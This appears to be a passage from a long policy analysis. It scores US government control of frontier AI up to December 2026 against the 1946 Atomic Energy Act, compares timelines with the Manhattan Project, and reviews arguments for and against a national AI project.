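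The new department would resemble the Atomic Energy Commission as a single agency for one technology, but its purpose would be almost the opposite. Congress took atomic energy away from private companies so that the government could develop it, and the Commission went on to build thousands of bombs. The Sanders-Casar bill would pause AI development. The pause would also cover research, whereas Section 7 left private research alone and gave peaceful uses a route to approval.

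Deciding which precursors to list raises the same problem Congress faced when it tried to separate basic from technical information about the atom. Developers can work around a short list, but a long one may include systems that people already use, which is Reason's objection. Enforcement would also be harder than it was for the Commission, which could withhold fissile material from anyone who broke the rules, because developers already have their chips.

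The bill has not become law, so it scores 0. If Congress passed it as described, it would score 4 for permission, because the scale has no higher step for a ban. Its score for material would not change, since banning a technology does not transfer it to the government. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027. In November Casar named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress.

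### The scores for permission

| Subject and date | In law | In practice |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic energy, 1946 | 4 | 4 |
| Atomic energy, 1955 | 3 | 4 |
| Atomic energy, 1970 | 3 | 3 |
| Frontier AI, end of 2022 | 0 | 0 |
| Frontier AI, end of 2024 | 2 | 2 |
| Frontier AI, peak in June 2026 | 2 | 2 |
| Frontier AI, December 2026 | 1 | 1 |

The 1955 scores for atomic energy match those for laboratories, again because companies could by then own reactors but had hardly built any.

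The score for 2022 is zero, despite the controls on selling advanced chips to China that began that October, because American developers could still build, release and use any model they liked. Someone who counts the chips as part of the technology could give a 2, since section 7 covered exports of equipment. The score for the end of 2024 is based on the 2023 order's reporting duty, which was binding but only required companies to provide information.

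The June 2026 order also scores 2, as it did for people. The scale is too coarse to show that having to file a report is a much lighter burden than having to withdraw a product worldwide. On severity alone, June was clearly the peak.

The score in law for December 2026 is 1, because the framework and the accord are both voluntary. The score in practice is also 1, because no binding control on a model's release is known to have followed the June order. Someone who believes that no leading company would now dare to refuse the review could defend a practice score of 2.

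## The nuclear timetable applied to the years 2020 to 2026

No control on frontier AI scores above 1 in December 2026. But American atomic policy would also have scored close to zero in December 1941, three years after the discovery of fission, and the state monopoly came less than five years later. Low scores could therefore mean that Washington has left the nuclear path or that it is still early on it. Telling these apart requires matching an AI event with a nuclear one and counting forward. Depending on the match, a law like the 1946 Act was due in November 2023 or will be due in spring 2027 or around the start of 2028.

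### Secrecy without the government

For a year and a half after Hahn and Strassmann discovered fission in December 1938, physicists were the only people in the United States who tried to keep the subject secret. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* describes two attempts.

Leo Szilard, who had been thinking about chain reactions since 1933, raised the idea with Enrico Fermi at Columbia University in January 1939. Fermi answered, "Nuts!" In March, their experiments showed that fission releases neutrons, and German troops marched into what was left of Czechoslovakia. Fermi then reluctantly agreed to ask the *Physical Review*, the main American physics journal, to hold back their papers.

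Szilard's circle then telegraphed Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris to propose a pact. Physicists would keep submitting papers to journals, so that nobody lost credit for a discovery, but the journals would not print them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange the manuscripts privately. Two leading British physicists agreed to support the plan. Joliot's team refused in early April, partly because a mistaken press report had led them to think that the Americans had already published. The team's next paper appeared on 22 April and prompted official uranium research in Britain and Germany.

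The second attempt came after war broke out in Europe. In April 1940 an admiral told the government's uranium committee that the scientists might want to censor themselves. In June two physicists at Berkeley published the first step towards making plutonium, and colleagues as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin, who sat on a National Research Council committee, took it upon himself to ask journal editors to send him papers on fission before printing them. Within weeks his committee controlled everything that American physicists published on the subject. This attempt scores 0 on the scale used here, or 1 if the admiral's remark counts as a request.

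The government took over in 1942. The National Park Service dates the Army's Manhattan District to 18 June, while Gosling dates it to 13 August. The calculations below use the August date, though starting eight weeks earlier would change them little.

### Three ways to line up the calendars

OpenAI described GPT-3, a model that could write passable text on almost any subject, in a paper published on 28 May 2020. GPT-3 resembles the discovery of fission because it showed specialists what might be possible while most other people paid no attention. ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI released to the public on 30 November 2022, resembles Hiroshima because it was how most people learned that the technology existed. Claude Mythos Preview resembles Hiroshima in a different way, because it looked like a weapon. It was so good at hacking that in April 2026 Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations.

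From the middle of December 1938 to 1 August 1946 is seven years and seven and a half months. Adding that to 28 May 2020 gives the middle of January 2028. From Hiroshima to the Act is 360 days, which gives 25 November 2023 for ChatGPT and a date between 27 March and 25 April 2027 for Mythos Preview. The other nuclear events can be moved by the same amounts:

| Nuclear event | Date | If GPT-3 matches fission | If ChatGPT matches Hiroshima | If Mythos Preview matches Hiroshima |
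|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery of fission | December 1938 | May 2020 | April 2016 | August 2019 |
| Secrecy pact fails | April 1939 | September 2020 | July 2016 | December 2019 |
| Breit's censorship | June 1940 | November 2021 | October 2017 | February 2021 |
| Army control | August 1942 | January 2024 | December 2019 | April 2023 |
| Hiroshima | August 1945 | January 2027 | November 2022 | April 2026 |
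| The Act | August 1946 | January 2028 | November 2023 | Spring 2027 |

### GPT-3 as fission

In this imagined history, a worried researcher spends the summer of 2020 trying to persuade the leading laboratories to stop publishing on large models. The attempt fails in September, when one of them posts its results anyway. A second attempt succeeds in late 2021, and a committee of researchers begins reading every American paper on training before it is published. ChatGPT is never released to the public. In January 2024 the Pentagon takes over the work. The public learns of this in January 2027, and Congress passes a law a year later.

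On this timetable, early December 2026 corresponds to late June 1945, about three weeks before the first test explosion. No law would exist yet, but other things should have been visible for some time:

- an end to American papers on training large models, from late 2021;
- no products for the public built on such models;
- well-known researchers leaving, from early 2024, for an employer that nobody names;
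- huge building sites with no announced customer, since the Army could hide the purpose of Oak Ridge and Hanford but not the construction.

The first two did not happen. Meta was still publishing a large model's weights in July 2024. ChatGPT's release corresponds to June 1941 on the nuclear timetable, about a year and a half before the first reactor ran. Some secrecy did develop, as with GPT-4, but AI companies mostly keep their results from one another, whereas Szilard wanted friendly laboratories to share theirs and keep them from dictatorships.

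The law is not yet due on this timetable, but AI stopped following the nuclear pattern years ago, at the stage when nuclear physicists had begun to censor themselves. Only a secret government programme running alongside the companies could still fit that pattern.

### ChatGPT as Hiroshima

On the nuclear timetable, the President would have asked Congress for an AI control law on 27 January 2023. That is 58 days after ChatGPT's release, the same interval as between Hiroshima and Truman's request. A senator would have introduced a rival bill in mid-April, and the President would have signed that bill on 25 November. An AI Commission would have taken over the companies' largest computers and the weights of their best models on 25 April 2024.

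By December 2026 the Commission would have been running the industry for more than two and a half years, and its control would be obvious to the public. Federal agents would be interviewing researchers' neighbours, and companies would need a licence to sell access to a frontier model. None of this exists, so if this match is accepted, the United States did not follow the nuclear path.

President Biden signed the 2023 order on 30 October, 334 days after ChatGPT's release and 26 days ahead of the nuclear schedule. But the order only required companies to report, and it lasted less than fifteen months.

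This match has two weaknesses. ChatGPT destroyed nothing, and the state had not taken over AI development in December 2019, as it would have under the nuclear timetable. Congress therefore had no state programme to hand to a new agency, and 360 days is very little time to take over private companies. The lack of a state programme also weakens the match with Mythos Preview.

### Mythos Preview as Hiroshima

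In this version the President asks for a law in June 2026, the Senate sets up a special committee, and a rival bill appears between mid-August and mid-September. Around October, news of foreign spies hardens the senators' views. December 2026 corresponds to April 1946, when McMahon's bill was still before the Senate. Even then, some of the pressure was for openness. APS News (2024) describes a statement that reached the *Physical Review* that month, in favour of releasing papers withheld during the war and reporting that the Army wanted to change its restrictions.

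By now, therefore, the public should have seen:

- a presidential request for a law giving the government control;
- a congressional committee working on little else;
- a serious bill for state ownership;
- a spy case that changes the debate.

Some real events fall close to these dates. Trump signed his order on frontier models on 2 June, about two months after Mythos Preview appeared. Sanders and Casar introduced their bill in September, and federal agents arrested the OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recorder in October. These coincidences are weaker evidence than they look, because 2026 had so much AI news that almost any timetable would have matched something. The events also differ in substance from those in the timetable. Trump's order created no licence, the Sanders-Casar bill would pause AI development instead of nationalising it, and the arrest has not led to any known legislation.

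Congress will probably not enact a law by the end of spring 2027. Bills in the current Congress lapse in early January. Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act 224 days after McMahon introduced it. At that speed, a bill introduced in the first days of January 2027 would reach the President in mid-August.

### How much weight the due dates can bear

The 360-day interval comes from a single case and could easily have been shorter. If Congress had passed the May-Johnson bill by the end of October 1945, the interval would have been 86 days, and the law matched to Mythos Preview would have been due by late July 2026. The due date depends even more on which AI event is matched to which nuclear one. If the transformer paper of June 2017 was AI's equivalent of the discovery of fission, the law was due in January 2025, the month Trump rescinded the 2023 order.

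AI may also not have had its Hiroshima yet. The bomb killed tens of thousands of people in one morning, and no AI model has done anything comparable. On that view, the 360 days have not begun, and the absence of a law in December 2026 is very weak evidence of what Congress would do after such an event.

### What Georgy Flerov noticed

The lack of a public AI law doesn't rule out a secret AI programme. In June 1945, public documents contained almost nothing about American atomic policy, which the government had worked hard to keep secret. On 28 June 1943 the Office of Censorship asked 2,000 daily newspapers, 11,000 weeklies and every radio station not to mention atomic energy, cyclotrons or heavy water, according to the New York Review of Science Fiction's *Beyond "Deadline"* (2017).

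One outsider, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov, did detect the atomic programme. In 1940 he and Konstantin Petrzhak had found that uranium sometimes splits without being hit by a neutron. A Soviet colleague later remarked that the complete lack of any American response to this discovery helped convince the Soviets that a bomb was under way, according to JF Ptak Science Books. Flerov also saw that American journals had stopped printing new papers on nuclear physics. He concluded that there must be a secret project and wrote to Stalin in April 1942, according to a New York Review of Books review of the historian David Holloway's work.

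Flerov was right, but the usual story of his letter is a little too neat. The Nuclear Museum's *Georgy Flerov* says it is unclear whether Stalin ever saw it. The museum's *David Holloway's Interview* explains that in October 1941, six months before Flerov wrote, a spy had sent Moscow a British report on the feasibility of a bomb. The security chief, Lavrentiy Beria, apparently suspected a trap. Stalin ordered a small project in September 1942, after other intelligence had arrived.

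The inference was also riskier than it seems now. Soviet nuclear research had stopped in 1941 because the physicists were needed for other war work, and American physicists might have stopped publishing for the same reason. The silence was informative because it covered a whole field that had published freely until shortly before.

### Traces of a hidden AI programme

Journals would be a poor guide to a secret project today. Leading AI companies already withhold many of their methods for commercial reasons, so a further silence would be hard to notice. The people working on it would be a better source, because any of them could talk. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* points out that a data centre involves extensive human networks, from researchers to air-conditioning technicians.

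Large-scale electricity use is harder to hide than people's whereabouts. A cluster of 100,000 H100 chips, a common Nvidia model, draws about 130 megawatts, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). The same paper notes that the reactors on some aircraft carriers generate up to a few hundred megawatts, so a government might be able to power such a site off the grid.

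*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) works out how small a site has to be before satellites miss it. A site with 10,000 H100s, or about 10 megawatts, needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of its size. A site with 1,000 has coolers like those on a hospital or hotel, and 100 H100s fit in a shipping container. One image classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones.

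Finding a building doesn't reveal what goes on inside it. The United States has 137 known cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of more than 10,000 megawatts, and they too run day and night. A secret programme could also rent part of a company's data centre, leaving no strange building to find. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests checking suppliers' records too, because data centres need many specialised components besides chips.

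Untraced chips leave the most room for doubt. Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures from the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They think much of the remaining 4.5 million could be traced too, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. The 10^26-operation training run in the earlier example needed 32,000 chips, about 3 percent of that million. The figures are global, so they are not evidence that a million chips are untraced in the United States, but they do not rule out a hidden American cluster.

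Nobody has publicly reported a group of leading researchers disappearing from public view, or a large American computing site that only a secret state programme could explain. The government's behaviour is probably better evidence. In early 2026 the Pentagon fought Anthropic over the terms for using Claude and complained of its dependence on the company. In June, Trump asked only for a plan for high-security computing centres in his memorandum on national security AI. A government with a better model of its own would have had less reason for either the dispute or the plan. The officials involved might not have known of such a model, just as Truman learned the details of the atomic bomb only after becoming President. But a small secret project is much more plausible than one that has overtaken the companies.

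### Aschenbrenner's forecast

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the book-length essay *Situational Awareness* on 4 June 2024. Its chapter *IV. The Project* predicts "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028, where AGI means artificial general intelligence. Such a project would correspond to Army control in 1942, not the law of 1946, and the forecast places that stage three to five years later than the timetable starting from GPT-3 does.

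Aschenbrenner didn't expect soldiers to take over the laboratories. The companies might work for the Pentagon as Boeing does, or join the government and the cloud providers in a joint venture. The argument was that no start-up could protect its weights from Chinese spies or should control what would be the most powerful military technology. Washington's mood would turn sombre around 2026 or 2027, after some frightening demonstration, and events would then move very fast. The essay gives enough detail to check:

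| Predicted sign | December 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI breaks into important computer systems, or causes a similar scare | Partly: companies' models broke into other organisations' systems during tests |
| Spies target the AI companies | Yes |
| The leading laboratories "voluntarily" merge | No |
| Congress provides trillions of dollars for chips and power | No |
| A few hundred researchers move to a secure site | No known move |

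The essay's forecasts about technology and money have been much more accurate than those about government. Varun (2026), in *On Leopold Aschenbrenner*, quotes a New Yorker profile that lists several as fulfilled, including spending on AI infrastructure that rivals the defence budget and models that outperform people with doctorates at intellectual tasks. Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, criticised the essay mainly for its assumptions about how soon AGI would arrive, but the political steps are the ones now behind schedule.

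Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, told a Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI were racing each other towards superintelligence (Kokotajlo 2026, *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*). Companies in a national project would not be doing that. A merger also looks less likely when the Pentagon treats one of the leading companies as a security risk. Writers still argue about public ownership. Adam Thierer opposed it in June in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and Ackerman demanded it in October in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026).

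The forecast has two years left, and Aschenbrenner warned that the change would come late. He compared it to March 2020, when the United States shut down and Congress approved trillions of dollars within weeks. The atomic programme also sped up suddenly, after drifting for more than two years before Roosevelt approved work on a bomb in January 1942. Groves took charge on 17 September and, according to the National Park Service's chronology, approved the Oak Ridge site two days later.

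Aschenbrenner still expects the pressure to grow. *AI Is Now Building Itself* (Faisal, 2026) discusses his investor letter of 24 November 2026, which predicts that 2027 could bring three years' worth of AI progress. He runs a fund that bets on AI, so he has a financial interest in this view. If AI does advance that fast, though, his political forecast will be tested within the period it covers.

Even if the forecast is correct, the result might not be a 4 on the scale. In a joint venture like the one the essay describes, private companies might keep their weights and sell civilian versions later, and Aschenbrenner calls the plan unusually private for a weapon of mass destruction. A law like the 1946 Act could also take years to follow. That Act came almost four years after the Army took control, and the same delay after a project that began between late 2026 and the end of 2028 would put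 the law between late 2030 and late 2032.

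## The combined score and the objections to the comparison

Frontier AI's five scores in law total 4 out of 20 in December 2026. Atomic energy scored 17 in 1970, the year with the loosest controls of the three nuclear dates. In the table, the first number in each cell is the score in law and the second is the score in practice.

| Control | Atomic energy, 1946 | Atomic energy, 1955 | Atomic energy, 1970 | Frontier AI, end of 2022 | Frontier AI, end of 2024 | Frontier AI, December 2026 |
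|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information | 4 / 4 | 4 / 4 | 4 / 3 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Material | 4 / 4 | 4 / 4 | 3 / 3 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 1 / 0 |
| Laboratories | 4 / 4 | 3 / 4 | 3 / 3 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 1 / 0 |
| People | 4 / 4 | 4 / 4 | 4 / 3 | 0 / 0 | 1 / 0 | 1 / 1 |
| Permission | 4 / 4 | 3 / 4 | 3 / 3 | 0 / 0 | 2 / 2 | 1 / 1 |
| Total | 20 / 20 | 18 / 20 | 17 / 15 | 0 / 0 | 3 / 2 | 4 / 2 |

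The AI total was briefly higher between the last two dates, reaching 6 in law and 4 in practice during the eighteen days of the order on Anthropic's models in June 2026.

The score for law rose from 3 to 4, but the measures that earned the points changed. At the end of 2024, two of the three points came from a binding rule, the duty to report large training runs. In December 2026, all four come from measures that bind no AI developer: a government stake in a chip maker, a research programme at state laboratories, an offer of help with vetting staff, and a voluntary review of new models.

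### Four other ways to count

Government ownership should arguably count double because it made the other nuclear controls easier to enforce. A company that defied the Commission's licensing rules still had no fissile material. Doubling the score for material raises the maximum to 24 and gives AI 5 points in December 2026, or 21 percent instead of 20. Also doubling the score for laboratories, which the government owned too, gives AI 6 points out of 28, which is still 21 percent.

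Congress created the atomic regime by statute, whereas the AI measures in the table came from the President, the departments and promises by companies. If only statutes count, AI scores 0 on all three dates. This is a strict reading, because the 2023 order relied on the Defense Production Act. Counting orders made under an existing statute would restore 2 points at the end of 2024. It might also restore 1 point in December 2026, since most of the money for the Intel stake came from grants under the 2022 chip law.

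AI scores 2 points both at the end of 2024 and in December 2026 if the scoring is based on practical effect instead of formal law. The Intel stake and the Genesis Mission add no points under this scoring, and the end of the reporting duty cancels out the growth of insider protection at the companies.

The last test puts the 1954 Act at the top of the scale instead of the 1946 Act. The 1954 Act let companies own reactors under licence, so atomic energy's 3s for laboratories and permission become 4s. This raises its total to 20 for 1955 and to 19 for 1970, when companies could also own the fuel. The AI totals stay the same, because the definitions of 0, 1 and 2 don't refer to either Act. A more generous conversion would also raise AI's scores for laboratories and permission by one step wherever they are above zero. AI's total would then be 4 at the end of 2024 and 6 in December 2026.

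| Version | Maximum | 1946 | 1955 | 1970 | End of 2022 | End of 2024 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law, equal weights | 20 | 20 | 18 | 17 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| Ownership of material counts double | 24 | 24 | 22 | 20 | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| Statutes only | 20 | 20 | 18 | 17 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Practice | 20 | 20 | 20 | 15 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 1954 Act as the standard | 20 | 20 | 20 | 19 | 0 | 3 | 4 |

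### Which findings survive

These scores are ranks, so strictly speaking they shouldn't be added, but the main comparison doesn't depend on adding them. No AI score is above 2, even at the peaks, and no nuclear score is below 3. Frontier AI therefore ranks below atomic energy whatever weights the five controls get and however large the steps between ranks are.

Disputes about individual scores matter more than the weights. Four of the December 2026 scores in law could reasonably be 2:

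- information, if a court held that the Atomic Energy Act covers models that can design nuclear weapons;
- laboratories, because the Genesis order binds the Department of Energy;
- people, if the deemed-export rule counts;
- permission, if export controls on chips count.

With all four changes the total would be 9, more than twice the basic score but still 8 points below atomic energy's score in 1970.

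Two findings hold in every version of the score. Government control of frontier AI has never come close to the nuclear regime, even in its looser form of 1970, and no AI measure has been both binding and general. The claim that control has grown since the end of 2024 does not hold in all of them. The total rises by one point in law and stays the same in practice, and it falls if one narrow but binding rule counts for more than three advisory measures, which seems reasonable. The claim that control has grown since 2022 is more robust and fails only when the score counts nothing but statutes.

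### Two separate questions

The scores help to show whether Washington treated frontier AI like nuclear technology, but not whether it should have. People who want a state monopoly can see the low total of 4 as negligence, while those who fear one can see it as good sense.

Critics of the nuclear comparison often confuse whether the government should have copied the 1946 Act with whether it did. If AI is too unlike uranium for the same rules to work, that is a reason not to copy the Act, but it doesn't show whether the government copied it. Other objections do affect the measurement, starting with the choice of the Act as the basis for comparison.

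### The 1946 Act as a yardstick

The 1946 Act was extreme even for nuclear policy. Congress let private companies own reactors eight years later and nuclear fuel eighteen years later. Few other American industries have faced similar restrictions, so almost any policy would look weak by comparison.

All of this is true, but a later standard narrows the gap only a little. AI scores 13 points below even the regime of 1970.

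The objection limits what the total means. An American drug company can't sell a new medicine until the government approves it, which would score 3 for permission. But the company owns its factories and patents, runs its own laboratories and hires its own scientists, so its total might be only 3 or 4, even though few people would call the industry lightly regulated. A total of 4 therefore means that AI policy is unlike the nuclear regime, but the individual scores are a better guide to how strict the policy is. None of AI's scores reaches the 3 that medicines would get for permission.

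### One country and one technology

Some of the scholars Hatz reviews are wary of their own method. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that the development of nuclear weapons is a single case, and that the historical record may be biased. Ord adds that there are no direct counterfactuals in history and that complex processes rarely unfold the same way twice.

These are serious problems for predicting when a government will take over a technology, and they affect the timetables that put an AI law in 2023, 2027 or 2028. Measuring whether another policy meets a standard is less demanding, because a single statute is enough to define that standard.

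The single case did shape the choice of questions, however. From the end of 1917 to March 1920, the federal government ran the country's railways, while the companies still owned them and received guaranteed payments. A scale based on that episode would include a question about who manages the business day to day, and would probably leave out secrecy. Frontier AI would score close to zero on it too, since no official manages an AI company.

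### Requests, secrets and slogans

A government can achieve a lot through informal requests. OpenAI initially opened GPT-5.6 to only about 20 companies because officials had asked it to limit the release. The White House has also kept the terms of its 30-day review of new models secret from the public. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 25 organisations from the left and right have asked for the terms to be published. These organisations argue that secrecy entrenches the biggest laboratories while everyone else works without knowing the terms. If officials have reached other private understandings with companies, the practice scores are too low.

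The scores would have to be badly wrong to change the result. If hidden pressure added a full point to every control's score in practice, the total for December 2026 would rise from 2 to 7, which is less than half of what atomic energy scored in 1970.

Counting every request as control would be the opposite error, because officials also pressure banks and broadcasters without planning to take them over. The nuclear regime used requests too. When the Atomic Energy Commission asked *Scientific American* to cut an article in 1950, the magazine knew that refusing could lead to an injunction or a prosecution. OpenAI faced no such law in June 2026, but the government had cut off foreign access to Anthropic's models two weeks earlier. OpenAI's case is therefore closer to the magazine's than an ordinary request would be, and the peak score of 2 for permission in practice seems about right.

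Slogans are much weaker evidence. In a post quoted in Angry Planet's *Which Way to Armageddon?*, the Department of Energy called AI "the next Manhattan Project" and promised that the United States would win. The post scores 0, although rhetoric alone would put the US government near the top of the scale. The department's own AI programme depends on chips and computing credits from private companies.

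### A general-purpose technology in private hands

The most common argument against governing AI like nuclear technology is that AI has uses everywhere. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* argues that this makes the two technologies so different that policy based on the analogy is conceptually flawed.

Klyman and Piliero (2024) make the most detailed version of the objection in *AI and the A-bomb*, published in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, a magazine that Manhattan Project veterans founded in 1945. They argue that nuclear technology has a hard line between peaceful and military use, while AI does not. A country can buy fuel for a power reactor and agree never to enrich uranium or extract plutonium, and the United States has nonproliferation arrangements with nearly 50 countries. But the same AI model that helps chemists design medicines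 might help a terrorist make a nerve agent, and a tool that writes mass emails for a business can also write disinformation.

Klyman and Piliero overstate how clearly civilian and military uses of nuclear technology can be separated. The centrifuges that enrich uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs. In 1946 Congress could see no dividing line between the two uses and treated that as a reason for broad control, so the lack of a line in AI could be an argument for broad control too.

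Broad control would sacrifice far more with AI than it did with atomic energy, because AI is so widely useful. The rule requiring a licence for every practical use of atomic energy restricted an industry that did not yet exist, whereas ChatGPT had 100 million users within months of its release. This is a strong reason not to license every use of AI, but a much weaker reason not to license the training of the few most powerful models, because ordinary users never train one.

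Private companies also do nearly all the work on frontier AI. Klyman and Piliero count 51 notable machine learning models from companies in 2023 and only two from governments. They add that governments have no monopoly on chips, talent or know-how. Unlike in 1946, Congress has no state programme to hand to a new agency.

That is a strong argument against copying the 1946 Act but hardly one against copying the 1954 Act, which Congress wrote for private power companies. Several of the works in Hatz's review use reactor regulation as a model. One would have AI developers show, before they proceed, that certain risks are below a preset limit. Others propose a single outside agency with the expertise to audit developers. Hatz finds this part of the literature quite optimistic, although supporters of the approach admit that inspectors will find an AI model harder to understand than a reactor.

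### Software that copies freely

Unlike fissile material, model weights are easy to copy. Klyman and Piliero accept that AI also needs scarce physical inputs, and that the United States and China have more than two-thirds of the world's AI computing power. In their view, controlling chips can limit who builds a powerful model, but stopping the finished model from spreading will be nearly impossible. They point out that people can already download many models only one generation behind the best.

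The two *Foreign Affairs* writers whom Gibbons quotes see no nuclear counterpart to releasing a powerful AI model to the public. The civilian nuclear programme of the 1950s spread reactors and fuel around the world, but a supplier could stop sending fuel, whereas a developer cannot cut off access to a model once it has published the weights.

Defenders of the comparison largely accept this. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) argues that AI resembles nuclear technology in its consequences, not its physics, since failures in either could be catastrophic and irreversible. It identifies the speed at which AI spreads as the key difference and concludes that governments will have to act at "software speed". According to Hatz, Sastry and colleagues propose controlling computing hardware much as governments control uranium. But they note that chips are harder to detect because they aren't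 radioactive, and that published weights could undermine the approach. Baker is more hopeful, and thinks checking an AI treaty could be about as manageable as checking nuclear ones if inspectors concentrate on chips and prepare early.

The strongest objection to a 1946-style law is that model weights can be copied freely. State ownership of the weights is close to useless once a copy has left the country. Controls on chips and large training runs are more effective because they apply before there is anything to copy. But they work only for a time, and that time gets shorter as developers learn to train equally good models with fewer chips.

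The nuclear record on secrecy isn't much more encouraging. Ord concludes from Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project that key ideas would leak from an AI project even if its security were as tight as at Los Alamos. Rivals would stay close behind, leaving little time for safety research at the end. Ord therefore rejects plans to postpone that research until powerful AI is almost ready.

### The case against a crash programme

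*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) defends the nuclear comparison and likens AI chips to uranium, but it opposes a Manhattan Project for AI, in which a state would race to build superintelligence and then keep a monopoly on it. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI.

The argument is that a country with a monopoly on superintelligence could dominate every rival, and that if it lost control of the system, the rivals might die along with everyone else. They would therefore have good reason to stop the project before it succeeded, and could spy on it, sabotage it with cyberattacks or, in the extreme, bomb its data centres. According to Semafor's *Tech leaders warn against Manhattan Project-style super intelligent AI race*, the three write that the congressional commission's plan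 "assumes that rivals will acquiesce to an enduring imbalance or omnicide". Hendrycks told Lawfare that the United States also can't assume it will have a substantial lead.

They propose deterrence in place of a race. Each power would know that the others could wreck its project, so none would make an open bid for dominance. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The rest of their strategy would keep dangerous AI from terrorists and strengthen American competitiveness.

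*Against racing to AGI* (2025) also opposes a race. It treats deterrence as separate from racing, because under deterrence both sides would slow down. But it questions how vulnerable a large, well-funded state project would be to cyberattack. If a government could protect its data centres well enough, threats of sabotage would not deter it, and a crash programme would look more attractive.

The history of the bomb only weakly supports the prediction of sabotage. Soviet leaders knew about the American programme from their spies, but they built their own bomb rather than sabotage or attack it. But a cyberattack on a data centre is much easier than a raid on Oak Ridge would have been, so a rival today might choose differently.

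*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), based on a year's work and interviews with more than 100 specialists, warns that such a project wouldn't be easy to set up and secure, even for a willing government. An opinion article from Common Dreams objects on moral grounds. It argues that wartime officials used secrecy to suppress atomic scientists' dissent, and that the need to beat Nazi Germany remained the justification after that danger had largely passed.

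Gibbons says other writers have neglected three parts of the nuclear analogy: safety, command and control, and the Manhattan Project framing. She argues that taking them seriously shows that the American government needs "space and time" to address the threats from advanced AI. A crash programme works against that, because its purpose is to finish before anyone else.

None of these arguments is directed at the 1946 Act. Congress could own the chips, license large training runs and still order everyone to go slowly. Hendrycks and colleagues would themselves accept tight control of chips, which would raise the score for permission but leave the score for laboratories as low as it is now.

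### What defenders of the comparison want from it

Few people who defend the nuclear comparison call for state ownership. Chakravorti (2026), writing in *Foreign Policy*, prefers it to comparisons with electricity because both technologies carry systemic risks, need coordination and had early years of brinkmanship and inadequate institutions. Maness (2026), in *Nuclear Weapons Policy Taught Us How to Control Existential Technology*, wants to use the lessons of nuclear policy to control AI and keep humans accountable for it. Both writers could get most of what they want from licences and treaties.

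Tallarita (2026), in *Why would anyone build it?*, uses the comparison to explain why many people at AI companies keep building even though they think superintelligence might destroy civilisation. Tallarita read Richard Rhodes's history of the atomic bomb to find out why the bomb's makers carried on, and found reasons very similar to those AI developers give today. Tallarita thinks that if superintelligence is feasible, people are extremely likely to build it for some of the same reasons. That conclusion could support strict government control or, equally, the view that control will fail.

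The comparison can also distort people's sense of the danger. *Today's AI Threat*, from CISAC, Stanford University's centre for international security, warns that equating AI with a nuclear attack encourages the all-or-nothing thinking that made the arms race so dangerous. Its title suggests that nuclear winter is a better comparison than nuclear war. On that view, a law that takes effect only after an AI disaster comparable to Hiroshima might be tied to the wrong kind of event.

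Gibbons finds the analogy helpful as a warning against leaving enormous decisions to one person, and notes that members of Congress have proposed limits on the president's power to launch nuclear weapons. A law could similarly require several people to approve an AI release, without making anything secret or taking anyone's property.

Klyman and Piliero, who also criticise the comparison, prefer agreements that limit what countries do with a technology. One example is the American-Soviet agreement on incidents at sea, which required warning of dangerous manoeuvres. A similar agreement could require countries to give notice of large training runs. Klyman and Piliero would also require AI companies to assess risks in secure facilities before deployment, as laboratories do for dangerous biological research.

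In *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, LaRoche and Panda (2026) argue that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than building international frameworks, as it was with nuclear weapons. The American record fits the order they recommend. Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act within a year of Hiroshima, but the United States signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty only in 1968.
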